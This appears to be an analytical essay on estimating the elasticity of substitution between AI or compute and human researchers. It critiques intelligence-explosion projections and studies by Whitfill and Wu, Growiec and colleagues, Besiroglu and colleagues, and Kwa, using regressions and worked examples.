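*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, shows how much a projection can depend on an assumption about substitution. Their projection starts when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years, while the number of human researchers grows by 4 percent a year. They calculate that a century of technological progress in a decade needs about 600 times today's research effort. Even the conservative scenario far exceeds that, and it produces more than 300 years of progress.

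This calculation assumes that AI effort "can straightforwardly substitute for human research effort", so total effort is L + X and σ is infinite. To test a lower σ, we can keep the growth rates and the equation for progress (with λ at 0.75 and φ at −1.4) and replace L + X with the formula for effective researchers. The table measures research effort in multiples of the human researchers at the start, and progress as the number of years it would take at the ordinary rate of 1.25 percent a year. We hold the automated share fixed for the whole decade, although in practice it would probably rise.

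| Elasticity and automated share | Research effort after ten years | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 9.8 million | 280 |
| σ = 1, 50% automated | 7,600 | 123 |
| σ = 0.9, 50% automated | 356 | 74 |
| σ = 0.5, 50% automated | 5.9 | 22 |
| σ = 0.5, 90% automated | 148 | 75 |
| σ = 0.5, 95% automated | 592 | 104 |
| σ = 0.5, 99% automated | 14,800 | 171 |

(Solving the equation in continuous time gives 280 years for the original assumption, slightly less than the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse report.)

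With σ at 0.5 and half the tasks automated, the decade brings 22 years of progress at the normal rate. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, AI effort grows 25-fold a year and ends up ten million times higher than in their conservative one, but the decade still brings only about 23 years of progress. Most of their evidence concerns how fast AI effort will grow, which would make almost no difference in this case.

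However, half is a low share for their scenario, because they expect AI by then to be able to do almost all the cognitive work in research. If AI could do about 95 percent of research tasks, a century of progress in a decade would be possible even with σ at 0.5, compared with the σ of about 0.95 needed if half the tasks were automated. So a forecaster who accepts their description of AI and believes that nearly all research tasks are cognitive can accept their conclusion without settling the value of σ.

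The main difficulty is physical work, such as running experiments and building equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse combine cognitive and physical inputs in a Cobb-Douglas function, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If physical inputs do not grow, cognitive effort must first rise by an extra factor of 3.7 and then grow 43 percent faster to keep progress at ten times its usual rate. They allow for this with a large margin, but the Cobb-Douglas function sets σ between the two inputs at one, which assumes that fixed physical inputs never cap total research input. With σ at 0.5 and the same weights, unlimited cognitive effort could raise total research input only 3.3 times, which would make progress about 2.5 times as fast. If laboratories could also move all the money they now spend on cognitive work into experiments, at current prices, research input could rise 11 times, but progress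 would be only about six times as fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI would design far better experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and direct people and later robots to run many more. Better experiments and simulations are reasons to expect a higher σ, while more people and robots would raise the ceiling. Both effects are plausible, but building the robots could take much of the decade.

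MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that slow fields need not matter, because overall progress is an average across fields. A century of progress could come from mathematics and computer science even if medicine stood still. Benjamin Jones instead expects a second bottleneck in the economy, where fields that improve slowly limit the gains from those that improve quickly. The average is a fair measure if progress means the number of discoveries. But MacAskill and Moorhouse calibrate their equation to productivity growth in the whole economy, so Benjamin Jones's objection applies.

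## Estimating it from input prices at AI companies

AI companies' spending on compute and researchers is one source of evidence on σ. Over the past decade, compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that wants its research done as cheaply as possible should have shifted towards compute, and the size of that shift shows how easily compute replaces people. Whitfill and Wu were the first to make such an estimate for leading AI companies. They estimated a factor elasticity, between research compute and researchers, so their results are only indirect evidence on the task elasticity. They got two values, 2.58 and −0.10, from the same data.

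### From cost minimization to a regression

Call research compute K, the number of staff H, the price of a unit of compute r and the wage w. The company chooses K and H to minimize its costs, w·H + r·K, for a given amount of research input F:

F = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much to F as the last dollar spent on staff, so the ratio of marginal products equals the ratio of prices:

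[γ/(1 − γ)]·(K/H)^(ρ−1) = r/w

Since ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, raising both sides to the power −σ and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/H) = σ·ln[γ/(1 − γ)] + σ·ln(w/r)

This is a straight line with slope σ, so an economist who knows K, H, w and r for enough companies and years can estimate σ by regressing ln(K/H) on ln(w/r).

The method is attractive because it needs no measure of research output. But it assumes that a company does whatever amount of research it chooses at the lowest possible cost, given the prices in the data, and that it can adjust both inputs freely within the year. Whitfill and Wu treat buying compute to train and serve products as a separate decision.

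### Four companies and 27 company-years

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. These ranges add up to 25 company-years, but the regressions use 27. The table lists the source of each variable. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

| Variable | Source | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from the data company PitchBook | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
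| Training compute | A public database of notable AI models, summed by company and year | A year without a major release has the same training compute as the year before |
| Research compute | One third of training compute, from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024 | The ratio is the same in every company and year |
| Wage | Financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | Salary is a constant 40 percent of total pay |
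| Compute price | Cloud rental prices per unit of computation | A guess at which chips each company used in each year |

The regression gives each company its own constant, so it compares each company only with itself in other years. The slope, which estimates σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data raises the standard error to 0.66, which still leaves σ clearly above one. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute leads a company to use 380 times as much compute per employee.

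### Counting experiments instead of compute

Whitfill and Wu then consider that a fixed amount of compute may buy less useful research as models grow. An experiment that was informative about a small model in 2016 may say little about a model thousands of times larger. They therefore replace research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x·K_res/K_tra

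K_res is research compute, K_tra is training compute, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a full training run is just as informative, x is 1,000. One experiment now costs r·K_tra/x, and the same cost minimization gives

ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln K_tra

Adding training compute to the regression in this way lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The true σ cannot be negative, and −0.10 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu therefore interpret the result as near-perfect complementarity, meaning that extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra experiments.

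In this hypothetical example, the same company records support both conclusions. Over ten years, the price of compute falls to a tenth of its initial level, wages double, the company's research and training compute each rise a thousandfold, and its staff grows fivefold. If compute is the input, compute per employee rises 200-fold and wages rise 20-fold relative to the price of compute, so σ is ln 200/ln 20, or 1.77. But a frontier experiment now needs a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The company runs the same number of these experiments with five times the staff, so experiments per employee fall to a fifth, and σ is ln 5/ln 50, or 0.41, when experiments are the input.

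In both calculations, the company's spending on compute has risen tenfold relative to its spending on staff. A growing share of spending implies substitutes if the input got cheaper, as compute did, and complements if it got more expensive, as frontier experiments did. The first calculation must therefore give a σ above one, and the second a σ below one, whenever compute's share of spending grows while chips get cheaper and frontier experiments get more expensive.

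The choice between the two depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu note that x has no effect on the estimate if it stays constant. If x also rose 100-fold in the example, because researchers got better at learning from small experiments, the cost of a frontier-equivalent experiment would halve relative to wages instead of rising 50-fold. The second calculation would give a σ of 4.3. Historical data on how large an experiment had to be before laboratories trusted a new method would therefore help more than another few years of wage data.

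### A constant number of experiments

The second estimate has a more basic problem. Research compute is one third of training compute in every observation, so E is always x/3. The number of frontier experiments each company runs therefore never changes, so the data cannot show how companies trade off experiments against staff.

To see what the regression measures instead, replace K_res with K_tra/3:

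ln K_tra − ln 3 − ln H = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln K_tra

Training compute is now on both sides. Subtracting ln K_tra from both sides, reversing the signs and putting ln 3 into the constant leaves

ln H = constant − σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln K_tra

Regressing headcount on relative prices and training compute gives exactly the original estimate of σ with the sign reversed. The −0.10 therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, a company had about 0.1 percent more staff when the wage was 1 percent higher relative to the price of compute. The original regression's R² of 0.98 isn't reassuring, because having training compute on both sides guarantees a close fit.

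The equation can also be used to test the model. In the original version, the coefficient on training compute should equal 1 − σ, which would be 1.10 here, but Whitfill and Wu do not report it. The headcount version suggests that the model fails the test. With σ at −0.10, staff should shrink when frontier experiments become more expensive relative to wages, and the invented company would have lost a third of its staff instead of growing fivefold. Real AI companies hired rapidly while, according to the paper, the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

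If the two coefficients had to agree, σ would be the slope of ln H against ln(r·K_tra/w). A company whose staff grew as frontier runs became more expensive would then give a positive σ, such as the 0.41 in the example. The estimate would probably still be below one, but it would no longer imply near-perfect complementarity.

Whitfill and Wu also use the model comparison to argue against raw compute. They reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, but it changes σ a great deal. In an early version of the paper, they preferred the frontier-experiment estimate for this reason, though they called the logic far from airtight. The argument is weak with these data because any error in the training-compute figures enters both sides of the equation, so σ would change even if raw compute were the right input.

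### New figures on research compute

The one-third ratio was doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI traces it to reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute that year, with the research cost spread over several years for accounting purposes. If it was spread over two years, research compute would be $2 billion, or two thirds of training compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research compute from training compute.

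Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare the cost of the final runs that produced released models with each company's total R&D compute spending. Final runs took 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI. They took 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. If everything else counts as research, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on final runs, Z.ai seven times and MiniMax three and a half times. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the ratios of actual computation are probably lower than these spending ratios.

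Since the model database records the compute of final runs, using a ratio of one third understates OpenAI's research compute nearly thirtyfold. A reader of the early version raised a similar objection. The reply correctly noted that a constant error doesn't affect the estimated elasticity, because if true research compute is always q times the figure in the data, the constant absorbs ln q. The company-specific constants also absorb permanent differences between companies.

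However, both estimates change if a company's ratio of research to training compute changes over time. If the invented company's ratio had tripled over the decade, the raw-compute estimate would be 2.14 instead of 1.77, and the frontier-experiment estimate would be 0.13 instead of 0.41. If the ratio had fallen to a third, they would be 1.40 and 0.69. The figures from Denain and Wu cover about one year per company, so we can't tell from them which way the ratio moved. Several years of accounts from a single laboratory would make the frontier-experiment method usable for the first time.

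### Wages, hiring and the number of companies

Whitfill and Wu repeat the estimates on parts of the data and with other methods. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
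| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The standard errors allow for similarity among each company's observations, but the usual formula needs many companies and tends to understate the error with only four. All four were also exposed to the same decade of cheaper chips and larger models. Two series that rise together will produce a steep slope whatever the cause, so a better test would be whether compute per employee rises more in years when relative prices move more. The estimate from 2020 onwards, which covers less of the long trend, drops to 1.49 and is no longer distinguishable from one.

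DeepMind has the best wage data, and its estimates are close to those for the whole sample, so the imputed salaries at the other companies do not explain the result. Assuming a constant ratio of salary to total pay is still risky for companies that pay largely in shares, because those shares have become far more valuable. If total pay at the invented company had risen eightfold instead of twofold, the raw-compute estimate would fall from 1.77 to 1.21, and the frontier-experiment estimate would rise from 0.41 to 0.64. Growth in sales and product teams would have the opposite effect, because the number of researchers would then have grown more slowly than total headcount.

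If a laboratory cannot find or train people as fast as it wants to, an extra researcher is worth more to it than the wage. The wage then understates the price of labor, and compute per employee rises for reasons unrelated to the price of compute. One reader of the early version guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5 and doubling its chips by only 1.18, although the company spent more on chips. Under a Cobb-Douglas function and competitive prices, spending on each input should be proportional to its effect on output, but by the reader's figures the ratio was off by a factor of nine. The authors replied with OpenAI's 2024 figures, $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which reduce the gap to a factor of about three and a half. They accepted that hiring costs and bulk discounts on chips could bias σ and suggested adding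 the previous year's headcount to the regression.

Prices also respond to what the companies do. If better research tools let each researcher make good use of more compute, companies buy more compute and compete harder for researchers. Compute per employee and wages then rise together, and the regression overstates σ. When companies rush to buy chips, the rental price of compute rises along with the amount they buy, and the regression understates σ.

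Finally, the data show what companies gained from hiring more people. Companies could not hire researchers who thought ten times as fast, so even a perfect estimate from these years might understate how well fast AI workers could make up for a lack of compute.

### Productivity growth that looks like substitution

Better data would not solve the hardest problem. Suppose the productivity of compute, b_K, and of staff, b_H, change over time. Cost minimization then gives

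ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r) + (σ − 1)·ln(b_K/b_H)

The price regression leaves out the last term. If relative productivity and relative prices both change steadily, the regression cannot separate their effects. Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden proved in 1965 that smooth time series cannot identify both σ and the direction of technical change. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, compare this to estimating a demand curve from prices and quantities alone, when shifts in either supply or demand could have produced the same data.

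At the invented company, w/r rose 20-fold and K/H rose 200-fold. Each row of the next table fits these data equally well. If all the changes happen at a steady rate, each row also fits the data for each year.

| Change in the productivity of compute relative to staff | σ that fits the data |
|---|---|
| Rises 100-fold | 1.30 |
| No change | 1.77 |
| Falls to a tenth | 4.3 |
| Falls to a thousandth | 0.41 |
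| Falls to a ten-thousandth | 0.63 |

The frontier-experiment calculation (fourth row) assumes that a unit of compute loses research value in exact proportion to the size of the largest models, which grew a thousandfold. The raw-compute calculation assumes that its research value stays the same. Both are assumptions about productivity, and the price data cannot determine which is correct.

Progress in algorithms has the opposite effect, because it lets the same chips run more experiments. Readers of the early version pointed out that the raw-compute estimate ignored this, and the authors agreed. They assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months and lowered the price of compute accordingly, which reduced σ to 0.89. This changes the raw-compute estimate from substitutes to complements, although the paper describes all its checks as qualitatively similar to the main results.

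The correction seems to be incomplete, however. If better algorithms make each chip twice as productive, they halve the price of effective compute and double its quantity, but the equation in the reply changes only the price. If all the series followed steady trends, adjusting the quantity as well would bring σ to about 1.5. More generally, as long as compute's share of spending rises while its effective price falls, a consistent adjustment cannot take σ below one. The estimate of 0.89 is therefore poor evidence that the inputs are complements.

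Economists often deal with changing productivity by adding a time trend to the regression. Grossman and Oberfield object that this assumes productivity followed the trend, which nobody can test without already knowing σ. The trend may also absorb the long-run movement in prices, in which case the regression estimates only how companies respond to short-lived price changes.

Another approach is to estimate the production function together with the cost-minimization equations. In simulations, *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2010) found that this works better than estimating any single equation. But *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?* applied a joint method of this kind to Canadian data and could not separately identify σ and technical change. Joint estimation also requires measuring output, which the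 price method was meant to avoid.

The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that shifts relative prices without affecting the relative productivity of the inputs. Whitfill and Wu use the wages of skilled workers in each company's location, arguing that local wages affect what a laboratory must pay researchers but not how its research works. The estimates barely change, at 2.77 and 0.13. In the frontier-experiment version, the instrument is slightly weak, with an F-statistic of 9.9 against the usual minimum of 10. Because each company is compared only with itself, the instrument relies on changes in local wages over time. If those wages rose steadily while models grew and algorithms improved, the instrument would also be correlated with the inputs' relative productivity, and the estimates could still be biased.

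Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials. If a laboratory gave extra compute to randomly chosen teams, those teams would not differ systematically from the others in how productively they could use it. The laboratory would then have to measure how much research each team produced.

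## Estimating it from research spending and output

A production function can also be estimated directly, by measuring research inputs and output and finding the σ that best connects them. Unlike the price method, this does not assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. However, it requires a yearly count of new ideas, which have no natural unit.

Economists have mostly used total factor productivity growth and patent applications as proxies for research output. Total factor productivity growth is the part of economic growth that more capital and labor do not explain. It also rises when efficient firms gain market share, and David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi attribute about half of American productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 to such shifts towards high-markup firms. In some years it is negative, although the economy presumably doesn't lose ideas. Patent applications are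 more closely tied to research and their number is never negative, but a patent can cover a major invention or a trivial one.

### American research from 1968 to 2019

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, use patent applications in the United States as their main measure of output. They measure labor as hours worked in research-related occupations, using a monthly household survey. They build the stock of R&D capital from national accounts data on R&D investment, adjusted for inflation, with the perpetual inventory method:

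K(this year) = 0.85·K(last year) + investment(this year)

At a depreciation rate of 15 percent, a stock of 100 loses 15 in a year, and investment of 20 brings it to 105. The first year's stock is that year's investment divided by the sum of the depreciation rate and the long-run growth rate of investment. Published estimates of the depreciation rate range from 15 to over 30 percent, but the choice has little effect on the stock's long-run growth.

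The function they fit is a CES function in which the productivity of capital (b_K) and of labor (b_L) can change over time:

N = [a·(b_K·K)^ρ + (1 − a)·(b_L·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

N is the number of patent applications, and each series is divided by its average. There is no separate term for existing knowledge, so if ideas get harder to find, b_K and b_L have to fall. Growiec and colleagues fit this equation together with a second one for spending on the two inputs:

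ln[(r·K)/(w·L)] = constant + ρ·ln[(b_K·K)/(b_L·L)]

This is the cost-minimization condition from the price method, rearranged, so the estimate still depends on prices and on firms choosing the cheapest mix. The wage w comes from the household survey. The rental price r is the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds plus the depreciation rate, so a fall in real interest rates from 8 percent to zero lowers r from 23 to 15 percent. This measure of r omits changes in the price of R&D capital relative to other goods.

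Since σ and one-sided productivity growth can explain the same data, Growiec and colleagues have to restrict how b_K and b_L change over time. They try steady growth, growth that speeds up or slows down, and a trend with one long wave across the whole period. The table gives σ under each combination, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Productivity of labor | Productivity of capital | σ |
|---|---|---|
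| Steady growth | Same as labor | 0.84 (0.17) |
| Growth rate changes | Constant | 2.53 (0.92) |
| Steady growth | Steady growth | 0.74 (0.14) |
| Growth rate changes | Growth rate changes | 0.99 (0.17) |
| Steady growth | Trend with one wave | 0.793 (0.019) |
| Steady growth | Trend with one wave, a estimated | 0.760 (0.062) |

In every row but the last, a is fixed at one third, capital's usual share of national income, because there are no reliable data on its share in research. Growiec and colleagues prefer the last two rows, which fit much better than the others even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The simpler versions also leave errors that persist for years. In the preferred versions, σ is between 0.7 and 0.8 and clearly below one.

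The standard error of 0.019 holds only if the productivity of capital followed a single wave. Under the other assumptions, estimates of σ range from 0.74 to 2.53, and none differs significantly from one at the 5 percent level. Patenting grew slowly until the early 1980s, fast until the 2000s and slowly again afterwards, and the single-wave model attributes this entire pattern to the productivity of capital. Growiec and colleagues point out that laboratories adopted computers and the internet during the fast period, which is a plausible reason for capital to have become more productive. But patenting may also have sped up because firms started to patent more of what they invented.

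The next table keeps the preferred form of productivity and changes the data.

| Version | σ with a fixed at one third | σ with a estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.793 (0.019) | 0.760 (0.062) |
| Fewer occupations counted as research | 0.836 (0.034) | 0.810 (0.044) |
| Official figures for R&D employment | 0.687 (0.025) | 0.639 (0.057) |
| Private R&D capital only | 0.789 (0.017) | 0.815 (0.085) |
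| Productivity growth as output | 0.609 (0.053) | 0.601 (0.061) |
| Highly cited patents as output, to 2009 | 0.747 (0.033) | 0.837 (0.139) |

All twelve estimates are below one, and only the last is statistically indistinguishable from one. The labor data in the main version are questionable because they include all physicians, dentists and pharmacists, few of whom do research. The official R&D figures are closer to the inputs the model requires, and they give estimates of σ from 0.64 to 0.69.

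The differences within this range matter. With a = 1/3 and productivity held constant, unlimited R&D capital could raise research output by a factor of 4.7 if σ is 0.793, but only 1.9 if σ is 0.609.

### R&D capital and AI

Growiec and colleagues describe R&D capital as laboratory equipment, from researchers' computers to the Very Large Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, but their investment data may measure something broader. National accounts usually value R&D investment at what the research cost, and much of that cost is researchers' pay. If these data follow that convention, K is largely a stock of past research, and σ describes how well past research replaces new researchers. Their discussion of depreciation fits this reading, since they cite Zvi Griliches's argument that private R&D may lose value quickly because firms copy one another, which applies to knowledge rather than equipment.

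Even if K were purely equipment, it would be a poor proxy for AI that does research tasks. Computers took over some of researchers' work between 1968 and 2019, mainly calculation, and for that work the factor elasticity is an upper bound on the task elasticity. But most equipment, such as telescopes, works alongside researchers, so the bound does not apply to it. An estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for all R&D capital combines both cases in unknown proportions.

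It is also unclear whether AI should enter the function as capital or as labor. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI algorithms may be the most promising kind of R&D capital. With σ at 0.793 and a at one third, ten times as much capital multiplies output by 1.9. But an AI system that designs experiments does the work of labor in the function, and ten times as much labor multiplies output by 3.9. Equipment would then be the scarce input, as research compute is in Whitfill and Wu's model. The data end in 2019, so they can't show which description fits an AI researcher better.

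### When patents per idea change

This example shows how sensitive the output equation is to errors in counting ideas. Over the 51 years, R&D capital grew by 3.4 percent a year and R&D labor by 2.1 percent, so capital rose about 5.5-fold and labor 2.9-fold. Suppose the true σ is 0.5, capital had a weight of one third in 1968, and neither input became more productive. New ideas per year would then have risen 3.43-fold. An economist who sees only patents and assumes a constant number of patents per idea would estimate the σ in the last column.

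| Change in patents per idea over 51 years | Growth of patents | σ that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 6% | 3.23-fold | 0.25 |
| No change | 3.43-fold | 0.5 |
| Rises by 4% | 3.57-fold | 1 |
| Rises by 7% | 3.66-fold | 2 |
| Rises by 9.5% | 3.75-fold | infinite |

A drift of less than 0.1 percent a year is enough to make strong complements look Cobb-Douglas. The estimate is this sensitive because capital per hour of labor rose only 1.9-fold in half a century, and σ has little effect until the inputs are far out of balance.

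Actual patent applications rose fivefold, which is more than this example could produce even if the inputs were perfect substitutes. Either the inputs became more productive or firms filed more patents per idea, and the output equation can't be used to determine which. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have become more inclined to patent.

Their second equation solves part of the problem. If patents per idea rise at a steady rate, b_K and b_L appear to grow faster by the same amount, so their ratio and the estimate of σ don't change. A sudden burst of patenting does distort the estimate. Because the preferred model makes labor productivity grow steadily, the burst appears as a rise in the productivity of capital. Suppose patents per idea rise by a quarter above trend. With a capital weight of one third, the productivity of capital would appear to roughly double. If it had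 really risen by a fifth, and spending on capital relative to labor had fallen by 15 percent with K/L unchanged, the true σ would be 0.53. With the false doubling added, the spending equation gives 0.84.

The version that uses productivity growth as output avoids patents and still finds complements. But annual productivity growth changes little while the inputs rise several-fold, so the model offsets the growth in inputs by estimating that labor productivity fell by 2.5 percent a year and capital productivity by about 3.5 percent. The evidence on σ must then come almost entirely from the spending equation. The same is probably true of the main version, because the output equation can distinguish so little. If so, the study is less independent of the price method than its use of patents suggests, and a better rental price for R&D capital would improve it more than a better count of ideas.

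### Computer vision research from 2012 to 2021

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimate a production function for AI research, using individual research projects instead of national totals. They collected published deep learning models for two tasks, classifying images and detecting objects in them. Each model has a score on a standard test, which is a more direct measure of output than patents.

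They compare a model's accuracy P with the accuracy P₀ of the models that researchers used as a baseline at the time, and define progress as

g = ln(P/P₀) + ln[(1 − P₀)/(1 − P)]

Going from 80 to 85 percent accuracy counts as 0.35, and going from 90 to 95 percent counts as 0.75, because the second improvement halves the remaining errors. The capital input C is the computation used to train the model, estimated from its architecture or from the number of chips and the training time. For the scientists' input S, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records and institutions. The network compresses this information into a single number, which serves as the measure of the team's human capital.

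The main model assumes that σ is one:

ln g = constant for the year + k·ln C + h·ln S

The constant for each year accounts for the knowledge available to everyone at the time, so the estimates come from comparing teams that published in the same year. This is an advantage over the national data, because a shared trend in productivity can't be mistaken for substitution.

| Task | Models | Compute (k) | Scientists (h) |
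|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.11 (0.02) | 0.25 (0.09) |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.35 (0.17) |
| Both | 136 | 0.15 (0.02) | 0.28 (0.09) |

To test the assumption about σ, Besiroglu and colleagues use the translog approximation. A CES function is not linear in its parameters, which makes it awkward to estimate. Near σ = 1, however, its logarithm is close to the Cobb-Douglas version plus one squared term:

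ln g ≈ constant for the year + k·ln C + h·ln S + ½·ρ·k·h·(ln S − ln C)²

An ordinary regression can estimate the coefficient on the squared term, and dividing it by ½·k·h gives ρ. A negative ρ means that projects with a lot of compute and little talent, or the reverse, achieve less than the Cobb-Douglas function predicts. Besiroglu and colleagues then bootstrap the estimate by repeating it on 10,000 random resamples of the data. They do this for six models, two for each row of the table, one with a time trend and one without. They plot the results without giving numerical ranges. They describe σ as very tightly clustered around one in all six models, and slightly above one for the tasks with the most data.

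That precision is hard to believe. For object detection, the standard errors of k and h are nearly half as large as the estimates, and the method divides by their product, so we would expect the resampled values of σ to vary widely. The choice of units might explain why they don't. In the translog equation, k and h describe a project for which ln S equals ln C, and the location of that point depends on the units used for compute and talent. If the unit of compute is a single arithmetic operation, the point is far from any real project, and the calculation can push ρ towards zero whatever its true value. Growiec and colleagues avoid this by dividing each series by its average, but Besiroglu and colleagues describe no such step. They also acknowledge that their talent score has no natural unit.

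Two smaller problems also affect the estimate. The formula assumes that k and h add up to one, but the estimates for both tasks together add up to 0.42. Allowing for diminishing returns would multiply ρ by 0.42, raising an estimated σ of 0.83 to 0.92. The approximation also gets worse as the mix of compute and talent in projects becomes more lopsided, and compute in the image classification data varies by a factor of about 10,000. If the true σ were 0.5 and the ratio of compute to talent were spread evenly over that range, with a weight of one third on compute at the midpoint, the regression estimate would be about 0.61. This error is too small to make strong complements look like the Cobb-Douglas case.

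A more serious concern is that the study's measure of compute, C, covers only the final training run, not the trial runs in which researchers test ideas. A larger final run improves a model's accuracy even if nobody has discovered anything, so the estimate partly describes how training compute and talent combine to produce a good score. Forecasting a software intelligence explosion depends instead on how research compute and talent combine to produce better algorithms. The estimate would be easier to apply to that question if trial runs were always the same fraction of total compute, but Besiroglu and colleagues do not know whether they are. Teams that report their compute may also be the ones that use it best.

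People did the thinking in this research and AI was what they produced, so the study provides no evidence about whether AI can replace researchers at particular tasks. Research Professional News' *AI can produce huge benefits in R&D efficiency, finds study* (2024) covers a paper by Thompson and colleagues in *Research Policy*, apparently a later version of the same work.

### Differences between fields

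Neither study gives a separate σ for physics, biology or chemistry. Besiroglu and colleagues do report that American universities spend about 4 percent of their research budgets on equipment and software overall, 14 percent in chemistry, and 15 percent in physics and materials science. In computer vision, their estimates imply that a cost-minimizing laboratory would spend 29 to 44 percent on compute. These shares show how much each field relies on capital at current prices, but estimating σ requires knowing how the shares change when equipment gets cheaper.

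Besiroglu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other fields that adopt deep learning, because the same methods work on images, text and proteins. They caution that computer vision has plenty of labeled data, while in a field such as structural biology each new data point can require an expensive experiment. If data and compute are complements, extra compute is worth less in such fields.

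Growiec and colleagues leave individual sectors and other countries to future work. The elasticity within a typical field could be lower than their national estimate of 0.7 to 0.8, because the mix of research changed over the period. Computer occupations hardly existed in the late 1960s, but together with mathematical ones they made up about 4 percent of American employment by the late 2000s. A shift towards fields that use a lot of equipment can look like substitution, as with the firms in Demirer and colleagues' model.

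## Estimating it from how researchers spend their time

Researchers' working hours are a third source of evidence on σ, and using them requires neither input prices nor a count of new ideas. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half deciding what to test, and AI then makes coding four times as fast. If the two tasks are complements, extra code adds little without more decisions, so the researcher moves time away from coding. The researcher moves time toward coding if the tasks are substitutes, because an hour of coding now contributes more to the research than an hour of deciding. This method gives a task elasticity, the kind that determines the ceiling, whereas the price and output methods gave factor elasticities.

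### From time shares to σ

For the researcher, the price of a task is the time it takes. If AI multiplies the code written in an hour by g, a unit of code takes 1/g as much time as before. By the definition of σ, the amount of code then rises by a factor of g^σ relative to other work. Time spent is the amount multiplied by the time per unit, so coding time changes by a factor of g^σ/g, or g^(σ−1), relative to time spent on everything else. If s₀ and s₁ are coding's share of working time before and after AI, then

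s₁/(1 − s₁) = [s₀/(1 − s₀)]·g^(σ−1)

Taking logarithms and solving for σ gives

σ = 1 + ln{[s₁/(1 − s₁)] / [s₀/(1 − s₀)]} / ln g

In the example, s₀ is a half and g is 4. σ is 0.5 if the researcher cuts coding to a third of the day, 1 if the split stays the same, and 1.5 if coding rises to two thirds. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the same rule and points out that the two time shares reveal both σ and the gain in output, as long as people divide their time sensibly.

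Overestimating the speed-up, g, always pulls the estimate toward one. If coding falls to a third of the day and g is really 4, but the researcher reports 16, the estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Researchers may well overestimate g if they think mainly of the tasks that AI does best.

### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR applied this reasoning to a figure from Anthropic. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa presents his conclusions as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR dispute them. He adds that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, checked the mathematics but no second person did.

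Kwa knows neither g nor s₁. He assumes that coding took half of people's time before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that people divide their time so as to get the most research done. Code output is the time spent coding multiplied by the code written per hour, so the rise in code output, M, is g·s₁/s₀. Replacing s₁ with its value from the time-share formula gives

M = g^σ/B, where B = s₀·g^(σ−1) + 1 − s₀

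The amount of other work changes by a factor of (1 − s₁)/(1 − s₀), which equals 1/B. Researcher uplift, U, is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total output. It follows from putting both changes into the CES function:

U = [s₀·M^ρ + (1 − s₀)·(1/B)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = B^(1/(σ−1))

B is therefore U^(σ−1), and

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For any σ, only one speed-up makes M equal 8. The table gives Kwa's results.

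| σ | Researcher uplift (U) | Share of time on coding after AI | Speed-up per coding hour (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | impossible |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | 114 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8.0 |
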